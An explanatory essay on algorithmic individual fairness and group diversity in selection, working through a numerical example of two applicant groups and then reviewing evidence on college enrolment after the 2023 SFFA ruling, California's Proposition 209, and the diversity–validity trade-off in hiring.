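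The combination of hiring and promotion can be arbitrarily unfair. For example, a company could assign each candidate to exactly one fixed team, hire one team at random, and promote everyone on it if it is one particular team and no one otherwise. All candidates have the same chance of being hired, and all members of a team are treated the same. Yet a hired candidate's promotion depends entirely on the team to which the company assigned them.

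An auditor who checks each stage separately will miss this, and one who checks the whole process may miss it too. Suppose Alice and Bob are at distance 0.1, each has a 10 per cent chance of being hired, and they never end up on the same team. If hired, Alice would certainly be promoted and Bob never would. Their overall chances of promotion are then 10 per cent and zero, a difference within the limit, even though the difference once they are hired is the largest possible. The paper suggests comparing only those hired when promotion comes long afterwards, and comparing all candidates when the stages follow closely, as with a CV screening and an interview.

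A company could avoid the problem by designing hiring and promotion together, but then it could not change its promotion policy without redesigning its hiring. The paper proposes making the hiring stage robust to a family of possible promotion policies. Similar candidates must have similar chances of ending up in each kind of team. Two teams count as the same kind for a candidate if every policy in the family would treat that candidate similarly in both. When hiring, the company then needs to know only which promotion policies it might adopt, and can choose among them later.

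## Why similar treatment can shrink diversity

In the pool of 1,000 applicants, group B supplies a fifth of the applicants, but a cutoff rule gives it only about 9 of 100 places. The selector need not know anyone's group for this to happen, and any two applicants with equal scores get the same decision. It is tempting to conclude that treating similar applicants similarly makes cohorts less diverse. The argument for that conclusion needs four premises:

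1. The similarity metric tracks scores, so the distance between two applicants depends only on how far apart their scores are.
2. The distribution of scores differs between the groups.
3. The selector wants the highest expected performance and treats a higher score as a sign of it.
4. There are few places.

If all four premises hold, the lower-scoring group will usually have a smaller share of the cohort than of the pool. In this example, that makes the cohort less diverse than the pool under all three concepts of diversity. But this conclusion does not follow from similar treatment alone.

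### What each premise contributes

If scores had the same distribution in both groups, any rule based only on scores would give the groups the same expected selection rate. Equal averages would not be enough, because selection depends on how many people in each group score above the cutoff. If the averages are equal but B's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, B gets about 16 places when there are 100, and only two or three when there are 20. A group with a lower average can also be overrepresented at the top if its scores are more spread out.

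The selector's aim matters just as much. Under a flat lottery, which is individually fair, B can expect 20 of the 100 places whatever the scores are. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, considers adding an inverse condition, under which treatment must differ by at least as much as the applicants do. Eva finds this condition as well motivated as the Lipschitz condition, but Dwork and colleagues never adopted it. A selector that had to satisfy both could not use such a lottery and, with a metric based on scores, could not avoid some gap between A and B.

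A selector with a different aim can produce the opposite result from the same scores and metric. If a college offers extra tutoring to the 100 applicants with the lowest scores, about 36 of those places go to B, almost twice its share of the pool.

The premise about aims also assumes that a higher score means higher expected performance, across groups as well as within them. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) measures a selection policy's usefulness by the average performance of the people it selects, and measures disparity separately, as the gap between a group's selection rate and everyone else's. Taking the top scorers maximises average performance only if the assumption about scores holds. If scores misstate some applicants' expected performance more than others', a selector who cares about performance has reason to depart from the ranking.

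Although a cutoff rule doesn't use a similarity metric, the premise about the metric is needed to rule out the obvious correction, which is to take the top tenth of each group. That would admit everyone above about 1.28 in A and everyone above about 0.78 in B, and the cohort's mix of groups would match the pool's. But if two applicants each scored 1, the one in B would get a place and the one in A would not. A metric that tracks only scores puts them at distance 0, so individual fairness requires them to have exactly the same chance.

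*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. Suppose a model's predictions are distributed differently in two groups, and someone adjusts the predictions as little as possible until the distributions match. The adjustment has to depend on group membership, so some people in different groups who had the same prediction will end up with different results. Individual fairness limits the difference between two people's results to a multiple of the distance between them. The distance here is 0, so their results should have been the same.

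Dwork and colleagues allow the metric to depart from raw scores. They note that some college admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. They also describe a philosophy of affirmative action which holds that the metric misses potential left undeveloped because of unequal access to resources. On this view, the strongest members of one group are similar to the strongest members of the other, even if their scores differ. In the example, adding 0.5 to every score in B would make the two distributions identical, and any rule based on the adjusted scores would give B 20 expected places.

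So the conclusion depends heavily on who chooses the metric and how. Eva doubts that anyone has a principled way to choose. Basing the metric on the characteristics that best predict performance may not settle the choice, because equally accurate models can rely on different characteristics and so imply different metrics.

### Why scarcity makes the shortfall worse

A cutoff can produce a shortfall for B even when most applicants get a place. If there are 900 places for the 1,000 applicants, B still gets only 18 per cent of the places. The shortfall grows as places become scarcer.

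| Places | Cutoff score | Places for B | B's share of the cohort | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −1.41 | 164 | 18% | 92.0% | 81.8% | 1.1 |
| 500 | −0.10 | 69 | 14% | 53.9% | 34.4% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.21 | 9 | 9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.99 | 1.3 | 6% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 3.6 |

The numbers of places for B are averages over many such pools, so one of them is not a whole number.

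The reason for the pattern is the shape of the bell curve. Its height at a score *s* is proportional to exp(−*s*²/2) for group A and to exp(−(*s* + 0.5)²/2) for group B. Dividing one by the other gives

height for A ÷ height for B = exp(0.5*s* + 0.125)

This ratio grows by a factor of about 1.65 with every extra point of score. Since A also has four times as many applicants, there are about 4.5 people from A for each person from B at a score of 0, 7.5 at a score of 1, 12 at 2, and 20 at 3. Having fewer places raises the cutoff to scores where B is rarer, even though the gap between the averages stays at half a point.

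Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derive a general version of this result. Let Δ be the gap between two groups' averages on the quality that the selector wants to rank, *t* the cutoff, and ρ a number between 0 and 1 for how faithfully the scores reflect that quality. Within each group, both the quality and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. When the cutoff is high, the ratio of the two groups' selection rates is roughly proportional to

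exp(*t* × ρ × Δ)

Scarcity and accuracy therefore multiply each other's effect. A less accurate score contains more random noise, which lets in some people from the lower-scoring group who would otherwise miss out. For example, if the true gap is 0.5 and ρ is 1, B gets about 9 of 100 places. If ρ is 0.5, the gap in scores is only 0.25 and B gets about 14. The cohort is more diverse because the selector is worse at finding the people it wants, so this is a weak argument for inaccurate scores. But a selector who replaces a rough assessment with a more accurate one can make the cohort less diverse without introducing any new bias.

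Moon and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with two equally large groups whose averages were 0.5 apart. Selecting the top 5 per cent meant selecting 7.4 per cent of the group with the higher average and 2.6 per cent of the other. They found the same pattern in two sets of real risk scores. In data on American breast cancer patients, a model of mortality risk would place 8.8 per cent of Black patients and 4.5 per cent of white patients in the top 5 per cent. In data on 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency, 9.1 per cent of inner-city families and 3.2 per cent of the rest would be in the top 5 per cent. To vary accuracy in the real data, they added random noise to the scores. This shows how sensitive the rankings are to noise, but not what would happen if an agency adopted a better model.

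The cancer example also shows that the group with the higher scores need not be the privileged one. If the selector used the risk scores to prioritize patients for treatment, Black patients' share of the places would rise as places became scarcer. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, likewise find that relative disparities between groups grow as public resources become scarcer, and argue that ranking people by priority can intensify perceptions of inequality.

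Whether scarcity worsens disparity depends partly on how one measures it. In the table, as places fall from 500 to 20, the ratio of the selection rates rises from 1.6 to 3.6, but the difference between them falls from 19.5 percentage points to 1.7. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio, arguing that differences will always look small when hardly anyone is selected. The ratio seems right for diversity, because a group's share of the cohort depends on it. But individual fairness, at least in its usual form with total variation distance, limits differences.

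### The earthmover limit on group gaps

Dwork and colleagues prove exactly how large a gap between groups individual fairness allows. Their result uses the earthmover distance, which measures how far apart two groups are under the similarity metric. Picture each group as a pile of earth of the same total weight, spread out according to where its members are. A transport plan specifies how much earth, *h*(*x*, *y*), to move from each position *x* in the first pile to each position *y* in the second, so that the first pile takes on the shape of the second. The earthmover distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

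the minimum over all plans of the sum over all *x*, *y* of *h*(*x*, *y*) × *d*(*x*, *y*)

By the theorem, the two groups' selection rates under any individually fair rule differ by at most the earthmover distance. If no two applicants are more than 1 apart, the largest possible difference equals that distance.

The first half has a short proof. A transport plan in effect pairs members of one group with members of the other. Under a fair rule, the two people in each pair have chances of selection that differ by no more than the distance between them. Averaging over all the pairs shows that the groups' selection rates differ by no more than the average distance within pairs. This holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest average distance.

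To show that some fair rule reaches the limit, Dwork and colleagues write the search for the largest gap as a linear program. The unknowns are the applicants' chances, and there is a constraint for every pair of applicants. Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with one unknown for each constraint of the original. If the original is a maximization, the dual is a minimization, and the two have the same optimal value. Here the dual's unknowns are the amounts *h*(*x*, *y*), and the dual is the problem of finding the optimal transport plan.

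Because distances are at most 1, the resulting chances can be written as probabilities between 0 and 1. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's chance does not change the gap between the groups, so we can set the lowest chance to 0. The highest is then at most 1, because no one is more than 1 away from the person with the lowest chance.

Suppose the metric in the example is 0.2 times the difference in scores, up to a maximum of 1. Moving every member of B up by half a point turns B's distribution into A's, and each member moves a distance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 under the metric. So no fair rule can produce a gap in selection rates above 10 percentage points. One rule that comes very close gives applicants with scores below −2.75 no chance of a place and those above 2.25 a certain place, with the chance rising steadily in between. It fills about 530 places and produces a gap of 9.9 points.

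With 500 places, a cutoff produces a gap of 19.5 points, nearly twice what the condition allows. Among the rules that meet the condition, the one with the highest expected scores gives B about 84 places, compared with 69 under the cutoff.

With 100 places, the cutoff's gap is 7 points, which is within the limit. The cutoff still breaks the condition for pairs of applicants on either side of the line, but an auditor who compared only the groups' selection rates with the earthmover distance would miss this. The limit is also too loose to protect B's share when places are this scarce. A maximum gap of 10 points would by itself allow B as few as 4 of the 100 places.

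The stricter version of individual fairness, which limits the ratio of two applicants' chances, gives a very different result with the same distances. Each member of B can be matched with a member of A who is 0.1 away, and the chances within each match can differ by a factor of at most exp(0.1), or about 1.11. A's selection rate is therefore at most 1.11 times B's, so B gets at least 18 of the 100 places on average. But the cohort's average score can be no higher than about 0.1, compared with 1.7 under the cutoff. For the ratio version, Dwork and colleagues prove only that the earthmover distance is an upper limit on the difference in rates, and they leave an exact characterisation open.

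*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) summarises the theorem as showing that individual fairness implies group fairness if and only if the distance between the groups (which it calls the Wasserstein distance, a common name in statistics) is small. This is correct if "implies" means that every fair rule must produce similar selection rates. Even when the groups are far apart, some fair rules, such as a lottery, do not produce a large gap.

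The same paper describes an experiment in which Zhou applied a method for removing group disparities to Adult, a public dataset. For the same distance between groups, individual fairness was more likely to suffer when the distance came from a difference in averages than when it came from a difference in spread. The example of A and B, where the whole gap is a difference in averages, is therefore a hard case.

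### A smoother rule for the same pool

With the metric of 0.2 per point of score, a selector with 100 places can satisfy individual fairness by giving each applicant a chance of

0.2 × max(0, score + 0.27)

An applicant with a score of 2 has a 45 per cent chance of a place, one with a score of 1 has 25 per cent, and one with 0 has 5 per cent. Anyone below −0.27 has no chance. The expected number of places is about 100, and the rounding procedure of Bairaktari and colleagues can turn chances like these into a cohort of exactly 100 after a tiny adjustment. The rule also has their optimal form, which shifts everyone's chance by the same amount.

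B gets about 12 places under this rule, compared with 9 under the cutoff. The increase comes from applicants with middling scores, among whom B is better represented. About 41 per cent of B's applicants now have some chance of a place, while 4 per cent were above the cutoff. But the average score in the cohort falls from about 1.7 to 1.1.

This rule maximises the expected total score, which makes sense if the scores are a good guide to what the selector values. Bairaktari and colleagues also consider a selector who does not know how valuable each candidate is and wants the best worst-case result. If the original chances add up to more than the number of places, this selector should multiply every chance by the same factor instead of subtracting the same amount from each.

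Scaling leaves each group's share of the cohort unchanged. Under the rule that fills about 530 places, B gets 17 per cent of them. If the selector scales that rule down to 100 places, B still gets 17. So even among fair rules based on scores alone, B's share need not fall as places become scarcer. It falls when the selector concentrates the remaining places on the highest scorers.

| Rule for 100 places | Expected places for B | Gap in selection rates | Average score in the cohort |
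|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 9 | 7.0 points | 1.7 |
| Chance rises by 0.5 per point of score | 10 | 6.3 points | 1.5 |
| Chance rises by 0.2 per point of score | 12 | 5.1 points | 1.1 |
| Rule for 530 places, scaled down | 17 | 1.9 points | 0.3 |
| Lottery | 20 | 0 | −0.1 |

The formal condition therefore reduces the loss of diversity that a cutoff causes. Informal appeals to similar treatment often do the opposite, because people use them to defend strict ranking by score, which violates the condition.

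This cohort can be made more diverse with little loss in average score. Taking the top tenth of each group gives B all 20 places and lowers the cohort's average by only about 0.03. The much larger losses in the table's last column come from individual fairness, which gives nearly equal chances to people with nearly equal scores and so turns away many of the strongest applicants in both groups.

A selector could also randomise the threshold. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study applicants who can improve their scores with some effort, as students do when they take up activities to impress admissions officers. They prove that a fixed threshold violates individual fairness, however large the Lipschitz constant, because people just close enough to the threshold will make the effort and be accepted, while those slightly further away will not. If the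 selector draws the threshold at random and no narrow range of thresholds is too likely, the rule can be fair.

A random threshold would suit a bank that can make any number of loans, but not a selector with a fixed number of places. If the selector in the example drew one threshold for the whole pool, so that each applicant had the same chance of acceptance as under the smooth rule, the number accepted could range from none to nearly 570. Each possible cohort would also consist of everyone above a single cutoff, with B's share falling as the threshold rose. Individual fairness constrains each person's chance before the draw, and two rules that match on every applicant's chance can still produce very different sets of cohorts.

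### When parity leaves only trivial rules

A lottery always satisfies both individual fairness and statistical parity, so the two are never strictly incompatible. But there may be little else that satisfies both. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with loan advertisements.

Suppose a population of 1,000 includes 100 members of a protected group, *S*. The metric reflects something like creditworthiness and divides the population into two clusters. People are very close to others in their own cluster and very far from everyone in the other. The low-credit cluster contains 90 members of *S* and 90 other people, while the high-credit cluster contains the remaining 10 members of *S* and 810 other people. A lender wants to show an advertisement with good terms to the high-credit cluster and one with worse terms to the low-credit cluster.

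This plan is individually fair because it treats everyone within a cluster alike, and the condition doesn't limit how differently two clusters can be treated. But only 10 per cent of *S* would see the better offer, compared with 90 per cent of everyone else.

Suppose a regulator requires the lender to show the better offer at equal rates to members of *S* and to everyone else. Let *p* be the chance of seeing the better offer in the low-credit cluster and *q* the chance in the high-credit cluster. The rate is 0.9*p* + 0.1*q* for members of *S* and 0.1*p* + 0.9*q* for everyone else. These are equal only if *p* = *q*. The lender must therefore show the better offer to everyone with the same probability, so its gains and losses no longer affect who sees which offer.

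Without a parity requirement, a lender hostile to *S* could replace the less attractive offer with a message designed to drive people away. The lender would lose 90 per cent of *S* and only 10 per cent of everyone else, while still treating similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues conclude that individual fairness may fail to prevent some unfair practices when the groups are far apart under the metric.

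In the pool of A and B, scores vary continuously instead of falling into clusters, but the selector faces a similar choice. B's scores have the same distribution as A's, shifted down by half a point. Suppose a rule depends only on scores, never gives a higher scorer a worse chance than a lower scorer, and gives at least some higher scorers a better chance. B's expected share of the cohort will then be below 20 per cent, its share of the pool. If the metric tracks scores, a selector who wants parity must either give everyone the same chance in a flat lottery or give some lower scorers better chances than some higher scorers.

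Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove a more general result about predictions. Setting aside constant predictions and lotteries, they show that, under mild assumptions, the most accurate predictions that satisfy parity cannot also satisfy a Lipschitz condition unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. Relaxing the constant in the condition or only partly reducing the parity gap does not remove the conflict.

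For the A and B scores, for example, the smallest adjustment that makes the two distributions match lowers every score in A by 0.1 and raises every score in B by 0.4. An applicant in A and an applicant in B who started with the same score are now half a point apart. Closing only half the gap between the distributions would still leave them a quarter of a point apart, and because their original distance was 0, the ratio of the new distance to the original would still be infinite.

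Xu and Strohmer find that a looser definition of individual fairness allows more adjustment toward parity. It requires people within some distance ε of each other to receive results within δ of each other, so even people with identical scores can receive slightly different results. In the example, full parity is possible if δ is at least half a point larger than ε, and a smaller δ may still permit part of the adjustment. Whether this tolerance is acceptable is a moral question, because it determines how much group membership may affect the results of two otherwise identical applicants.

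### Minimum shares for a group

Some selectors are explicitly required to take at least a certain fraction of the cohort from a particular group. Dwork and Ilvento call this the constrained cohort selection problem and show that it sometimes has no individually fair solution, even when the groups are equally able.

Suppose a selector has 20 places for 60 applicants and must give at least half of the places to a group with 10 members. Each member has five counterparts among the other 50 applicants, all at distance 0 from that member. All 10 members are certain of a place, and the other 50 applicants share the remaining 10 places. At least one of those 50 therefore has a probability of selection of no more than 0.2, while their counterpart in the smaller group has a probability of 1.

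The general result uses the same idea as the pairing argument for the earthmover limit. If each member of the guaranteed group has the same number of counterparts in the other group, all within a distance γ, the groups' selection rates can differ by at most γ under a fair rule. No fair rule can meet a requirement that forces a larger difference. When some counterparts are closer than others, the limit is the average distance, weighted by the number of people at each distance.

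Dwork and Ilvento apply this to a university that needs some students who can pay full tuition. Suppose 100 applicants can pay and 1,000 cannot. Of those who cannot, 10 per cent match the paying applicants exactly, 50 per cent are within a distance of 0.1 of them, and 40 per cent are within 0.25. The selection rates of the two groups can then differ by at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.15. If the university admits 550 students, a proportionate share for paying applicants would be 50. Under individual fairness, it can guarantee them at most 63 places, or between 11 and 12 per cent of the class. A university whose budget depends on 80 paying students cannot guarantee that number and still meet the fairness condition.

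The example shows that the result limits guarantees for wealthy applicants in the same way as guarantees for minorities. Whether a guarantee is compatible with individual fairness also depends on its size. In the pool of A and B, the selector can guarantee B 20 places by drawing 20 names at random from B and 80 from A, which gives everyone the same 10 per cent chance. Guaranteeing B 50 places would violate individual fairness, because the groups' selection rates would differ by almost twice the 10 percentage points that the metric allows.

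## What happened to real cohorts

In the pool of 1,000, B's places fall from 20 to about 9 when the selector ranks everyone by score instead of taking the top tenth of each group. Real institutions rarely make such a simple switch. They weigh essays and interviews along with scores, and applicants may respond to a new rule by applying elsewhere. The closest thing to a test comes from American colleges, which had to stop using race in admissions in 2023. There is less evidence from hiring, and most of it comes from simulations on past applications.

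### The Supreme Court's 2023 decision

In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that the race-conscious admissions policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unconstitutional. The ruling effectively banned such policies at public and private colleges nationwide. A college may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if it bears on their character or abilities. The first students admitted under the ruling started in autumn 2024.

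Before the ruling, race could make a large difference to the admission chances of applicants with similar academic records. Puelz (2026), in *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School*, analysed more than 11,000 applications from 2021 and 2022 and found that the school favoured African American and Hispanic applicants over white and Asian applicants with similar grades, entrance test results and situational judgement test scores. The comparison can't account for qualities that only an essay or an interview would reveal.

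The most detailed study of what happened next is by Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard*. They linked the records of 12.6 million students who took the SAT or related exams and finished high school between 2021 and 2024 to their college enrollment records. They call Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students underrepresented.

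One part of the study compares students with the same test scores before and after the ruling. Among underrepresented students who went to college with an SAT score of 1500, the estimated share entering one of 12 "Ivy Plus" colleges fell from 25.6 per cent in 2023 to 18.8 per cent in 2024. The share barely changed for other students with the same score. The drop was larger for Black students than for Hispanic students. At a score of 1400, it was 5.1 percentage points for Black students and 1.5 for Hispanic students. There was no similar shift between 2022 and 2023.

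The other part covers the make-up of each college's entering class. It uses difference-in-differences, which here compares the change at colleges newly subject to a ban with the change at colleges whose rules stayed the same, mainly public colleges in nine states that had already banned racial preferences. Relative to that group, the share of underrepresented students at highly selective colleges fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, or about 18 per cent. At selective public colleges it fell by about one point.

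This is the clearest real case of the predicted loss of diversity. Bloem and colleagues show that the ruling brought underrepresented students' chances of entering selective colleges closer to those of other students with the same scores. When similarity is measured by test scores alone, colleges came to treat similar students more similarly, and their cohorts became less diverse. But the data cover only where students enrolled, so we can't tell from them whether colleges rejected more underrepresented students or fewer applied.

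*The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision* (Snider, 2026) used federal data to compare more selective colleges with less selective ones. At highly selective private colleges, the Black share of students fell by 1.8 percentage points and the Hispanic share by 1.7. At highly selective public colleges, no group's share changed by a statistically significant amount. Snider adjusted for demographic trends that already differed by college selectivity before 2024, and warns that simple before-and-after comparisons mislead. The comparison with less selective colleges may also overstate the change, because students rejected by selective colleges can enroll at less selective ones.

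The two studies also differ on income. Bloem and colleagues found that the share of students from lower-income neighbourhoods at highly selective colleges rose by about one percentage point. Snider found that the share receiving Pell Grants, federal grants for low-income students, fell by one percentage point at highly selective private colleges. Congress had widened eligibility for these grants in time for 2024, which makes them a poor measure of change, so Bloem and colleagues used neighbourhood income instead. On either measure, colleges replaced little of the lost racial diversity with economic diversity.

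### Where the students went

The Hechinger Report's *After affirmative action* counted first-year students at the 85 colleges that accept at most a quarter of their applicants. In 2024, the number of Black students fell by 18 per cent, from nearly 10,000 to about 8,200, and the number of Hispanic students fell by 4 per cent. Black enrolment fell by at least 40 per cent at 17 of these colleges. But the number of Black and Hispanic students entering four-year colleges rose from 2023 to 2024, including a 6 per cent rise at the main public universities of the 50 states.

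Researchers call it a cascade when underrepresented students who would once have gone to the most selective colleges enrol at somewhat less selective ones, which may then become more diverse. Bloem and colleagues estimate that because of these shifts, highly selective colleges in their sample enrolled about 2,800 fewer underrepresented students, out of roughly 74,100 students in total.

The concentration of losses at the most selective colleges fits the tail calculation, which predicts the largest shortfalls where places are scarcest. A simpler explanation is that colleges admitting most of their applicants had little reason to use racial preferences, so they had few preferences to end.

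### The classes of 2025 and 2026

Later figures come from individual colleges and are much less consistent. *Black enrollment is waning at many elite colleges after affirmative action ban* (Binkley, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of 20 selective colleges. At almost all of them, Black students made up a smaller share of the entering class in 2025 than in 2023.

In 2026, Black enrollment recovered at some colleges and fell further at others. The table combines figures from Muir's *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year* (2026), Brookings' *The complex ramifications of Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, and two 2026 reports from The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, *Black First-Year Enrollments Are Up at Amherst College* and *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University*. Dashes mark years these sources do not cover.

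| College | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 18% | 14% | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Yale | – | – | 12% | 10% |
| Princeton | 9% | – | 5% | 8.4% |
| Amherst | 11% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Duke | – | – | 7% | 5% |

*Black students as a share of the entering class. Colleges count in different ways.*

Columbia's share also rose in 2026 (Cane, 2026, *Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale*). At Johns Hopkins, Black students were 3.1 per cent of the class (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026, *Just Three Percent of Johns Hopkins University's First-Year Students Are Black*). The Asian American share there also fell slightly (Wolfe, 2026, *Black and Hispanic enrollment continues to fall at Johns Hopkins University*), so it does not always rise when the Black share falls.

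Some colleges changed little in the first year. *The Students for Fair Admissions Fallout* (VerBruggen, 2026), a brief for the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, uses federal data on more than 1,000 colleges. Across the Ivy League the Black share fell from about 11 to 8 per cent in 2024, but it barely changed at Yale, Princeton and Dartmouth. At Northwestern it rose from about 10 to 13 per cent.

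VerBruggen thinks such results deserve scrutiny but do not prove that a college broke the law. During the Harvard case, the college's own expert estimated that the Black share of the class would fall by more than half if Harvard dropped racial preferences and changed nothing else. But colleges could change other things, such as where they recruited and how much weight they gave to family income. Bloem and colleagues point out that rivals' decisions matter too, since a college that had given race little weight before 2023 might gain underrepresented students once its competitors stopped favouring them. An unchanged share is therefore weak evidence either way about how a college treats individual applicants.

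### Counting, chance and changing applicants

Whether a college reports a change in its racial makeup can depend on how it counts students. At Amherst, the Black share of the class rose from 6 to 9 per cent between 2025 and 2026 under federal reporting rules, which put students who name more than one race in a separate category. When everyone who identified as Black is counted, including international students, the share was 16 per cent in both years.

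Comparisons between colleges are just as fragile, because colleges calculate their percentages differently. Harvard leaves out students who did not report their race. They were 9 per cent of the 2026 class, so the reported Black share of 9.3 per cent is about 8.5 per cent of the whole class. Princeton University's *Princeton welcomes Class of 2030 that reflects continuing commitment to socio-economic diversity* (2026) gives shares of the whole class, including international students and those of unknown race. Excluding those two groups raises Princeton's Black share from 8.4 per cent to nearly 11.

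The number of Black students could in principle appear to fall because more students did not report their race. The Hechinger Report found that the number of students at highly selective colleges who declined to state their race rose by 64 per cent in 2024, or about 2,300 students. More than three-quarters of these extra non-reporters would have had to be Black to account for the whole drop of about 1,800 Black students, which is hard to believe, especially since 16 of the 85 colleges produced most of the increase. VerBruggen cites an analysis of California's earlier ban that inferred students' race from their names and found that the non-reporters were nearly all white or Asian. If the same is true here, colleges that leave non-reporters out of their published percentages understate their loss of diversity. Bloem and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they took each student's race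 from exam records instead of from the colleges.

The new federal student aid form was another possible cause. The government released it three months late for students entering in 2024, with many technical faults, and experts expected low-income students to suffer most. Bloem and colleagues argue that this can't explain their main result, because the losses were concentrated among high-scoring underrepresented students at the most selective colleges, while enrolment by neighbourhood income hardly changed.

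For the later classes, the complication is that several colleges brought back test requirements they had dropped during the pandemic. Harvard did so for students entering in 2025, and applications fell by 11 per cent that year, then rose by 15 per cent the next year, to 55,104. Harvard's losses in 2025 and 2026 therefore reflect some mixture of the ruling, the test requirement and a changing applicant pool. VerBruggen's estimates from 2010 to 2024 suggest that test requirements are associated with about 12 per cent lower Black enrolment at moderately selective colleges. At elite colleges, the estimated effect was smaller and could easily be zero.

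Some colleges blame natural fluctuation, which can be large in small classes. Princeton enrolled 1,414 first-year students in 2026. If each place had an independent 8 per cent chance of going to a Black student, the share would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points from year to year. A swing from 5 to 8.4 per cent is too large to come from this kind of chance alone. The applicants, the admissions process or students' choices between offers must have changed, and the published shares don't show which.

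None of these figures gives the groups' selection rates. A college's entering class depends on who applied, whom the college admitted and who accepted the offer. If Black applicants went elsewhere in 2025 and returned in 2026, the class would have become less diverse and then more diverse, even if the college treated its applicants the same way throughout.

### California's Proposition 209

California voters approved Proposition 209 in 1996, and from 1998 the state's public universities could no longer use racial preferences. In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209*, Bleemer (2021) followed everyone who applied to the University of California as a new undergraduate between 1994 and 2002. Using a difference-in-differences design, Bleemer found that the ban caused underrepresented applicants to move down to less selective colleges. Studies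 of other state bans, which Bloem and colleagues review, likewise found that underrepresented enrollment fell immediately at selective public universities, with little or no change in how many underrepresented students went to college overall.

The ban also deterred thousands of qualified underrepresented students from applying to any University of California campus, according to the published version of Bleemer's study (2022). This loss would not appear in selection rates, which cover only people who apply.

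Economists disagree about whether the students who cascaded were worse off. According to the mismatch hypothesis, racial preferences harm some of the students admitted through them by placing them at colleges where they are less prepared than their classmates. In *Affirmative Action and University Fit*, Arcidiacono, Aucejo and colleagues (2014) found that graduation rates rose by 4.4 per cent after the ban and that some campuses were better than others at graduating well-prepared students. Bleemer found that underrepresented applicants became less likely to earn a degree. Both findings can be true, because graduation rates among enrolled students may rise when different people enrol, whereas Bleemer followed applicants wherever they went. Bleemer's comparison is therefore the more direct test of whether the ban hurt the applicants it affected.

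The first drop in diversity was not permanent either. The University of California's *The impact of Proposition 209 and access-oriented UC admissions policies* credits two later policies that did not use race with substantially raising the enrolment of underrepresented students. One, which ran from 2001 to 2011, judged students partly by their standing within their own high school. The other was holistic review, in which readers weigh each application as a whole.

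### Ranking the same applicants with and without race

Enrolment data reflect both the selector's rule and applicants' behaviour. Re-ranking a fixed set of applications removes that problem, because the same people are in the pool each time. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) did this with an algorithm built for a selective American college, which ranked applications so that human readers could focus on the most promising. They removed race from the algorithm's data and compared the top-ranked groups with and without it.

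Without race data, the top-ranked applicants were less diverse, and their academic merit was hardly higher. In the example of A and B, taking the top tenth of each group also lowered the average score only slightly. When many applicants have nearly the same scores, swapping some for others changes the average very little.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much an applicant's rank depended on chance in the algorithm's training. Under any one policy, at most 9 per cent of applicants were consistently in the top 20 per cent. So more than half the places in that top group went to people whom an equally reasonable version of the algorithm might have left out. Removing race made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants. For individual fairness, this arbitrariness matters as much as the loss of diversity, because a ranking can separate similar people for no good reason.

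The experiment shows the effect on a ranking, not on an admitted class. Human readers make the final decisions and may correct or reinforce the algorithm's ranking. The algorithm was also trained on the college's past decisions, which were race-conscious.

### The diversity–validity dilemma in hiring

Psychologists who study hiring have known a version of this problem for decades. They measure a selection method's validity by the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. In the United States, some of the methods that appeared most valid, above all tests of general cognitive ability, also showed the largest gaps in average score between Black and white applicants. Employers seemed to have to choose between a capable workforce and a diverse one, a problem researchers named the diversity–validity dilemma.

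Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier researchers had overestimated how well many selection methods predict performance because they had overcorrected for range restriction. Employers see the performance only of the people they hire, whose scores usually vary less than applicants' scores do, and this makes the correlation between scores and performance look too small. Earlier researchers adjusted for this, but often applied the same large correction to studies of existing employees who had not been hired using the test in question.

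With more cautious corrections, the estimated validity of cognitive tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by a fixed scheme, had the highest estimated validity, at 0.42. The average gap between Black and white applicants was about 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests but about 0.23 on structured interviews.

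These gaps matter most when places are scarce. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and an employer uses a single cutoff that selects 10 per cent of white applicants. That cutoff would select about 1.9 per cent of Black applicants with a gap of 0.79, and about 6.5 per cent with a gap of 0.23. The method with the smaller gap also appears to predict performance better, so an employer choosing between these two methods would not have to trade accuracy for diversity.

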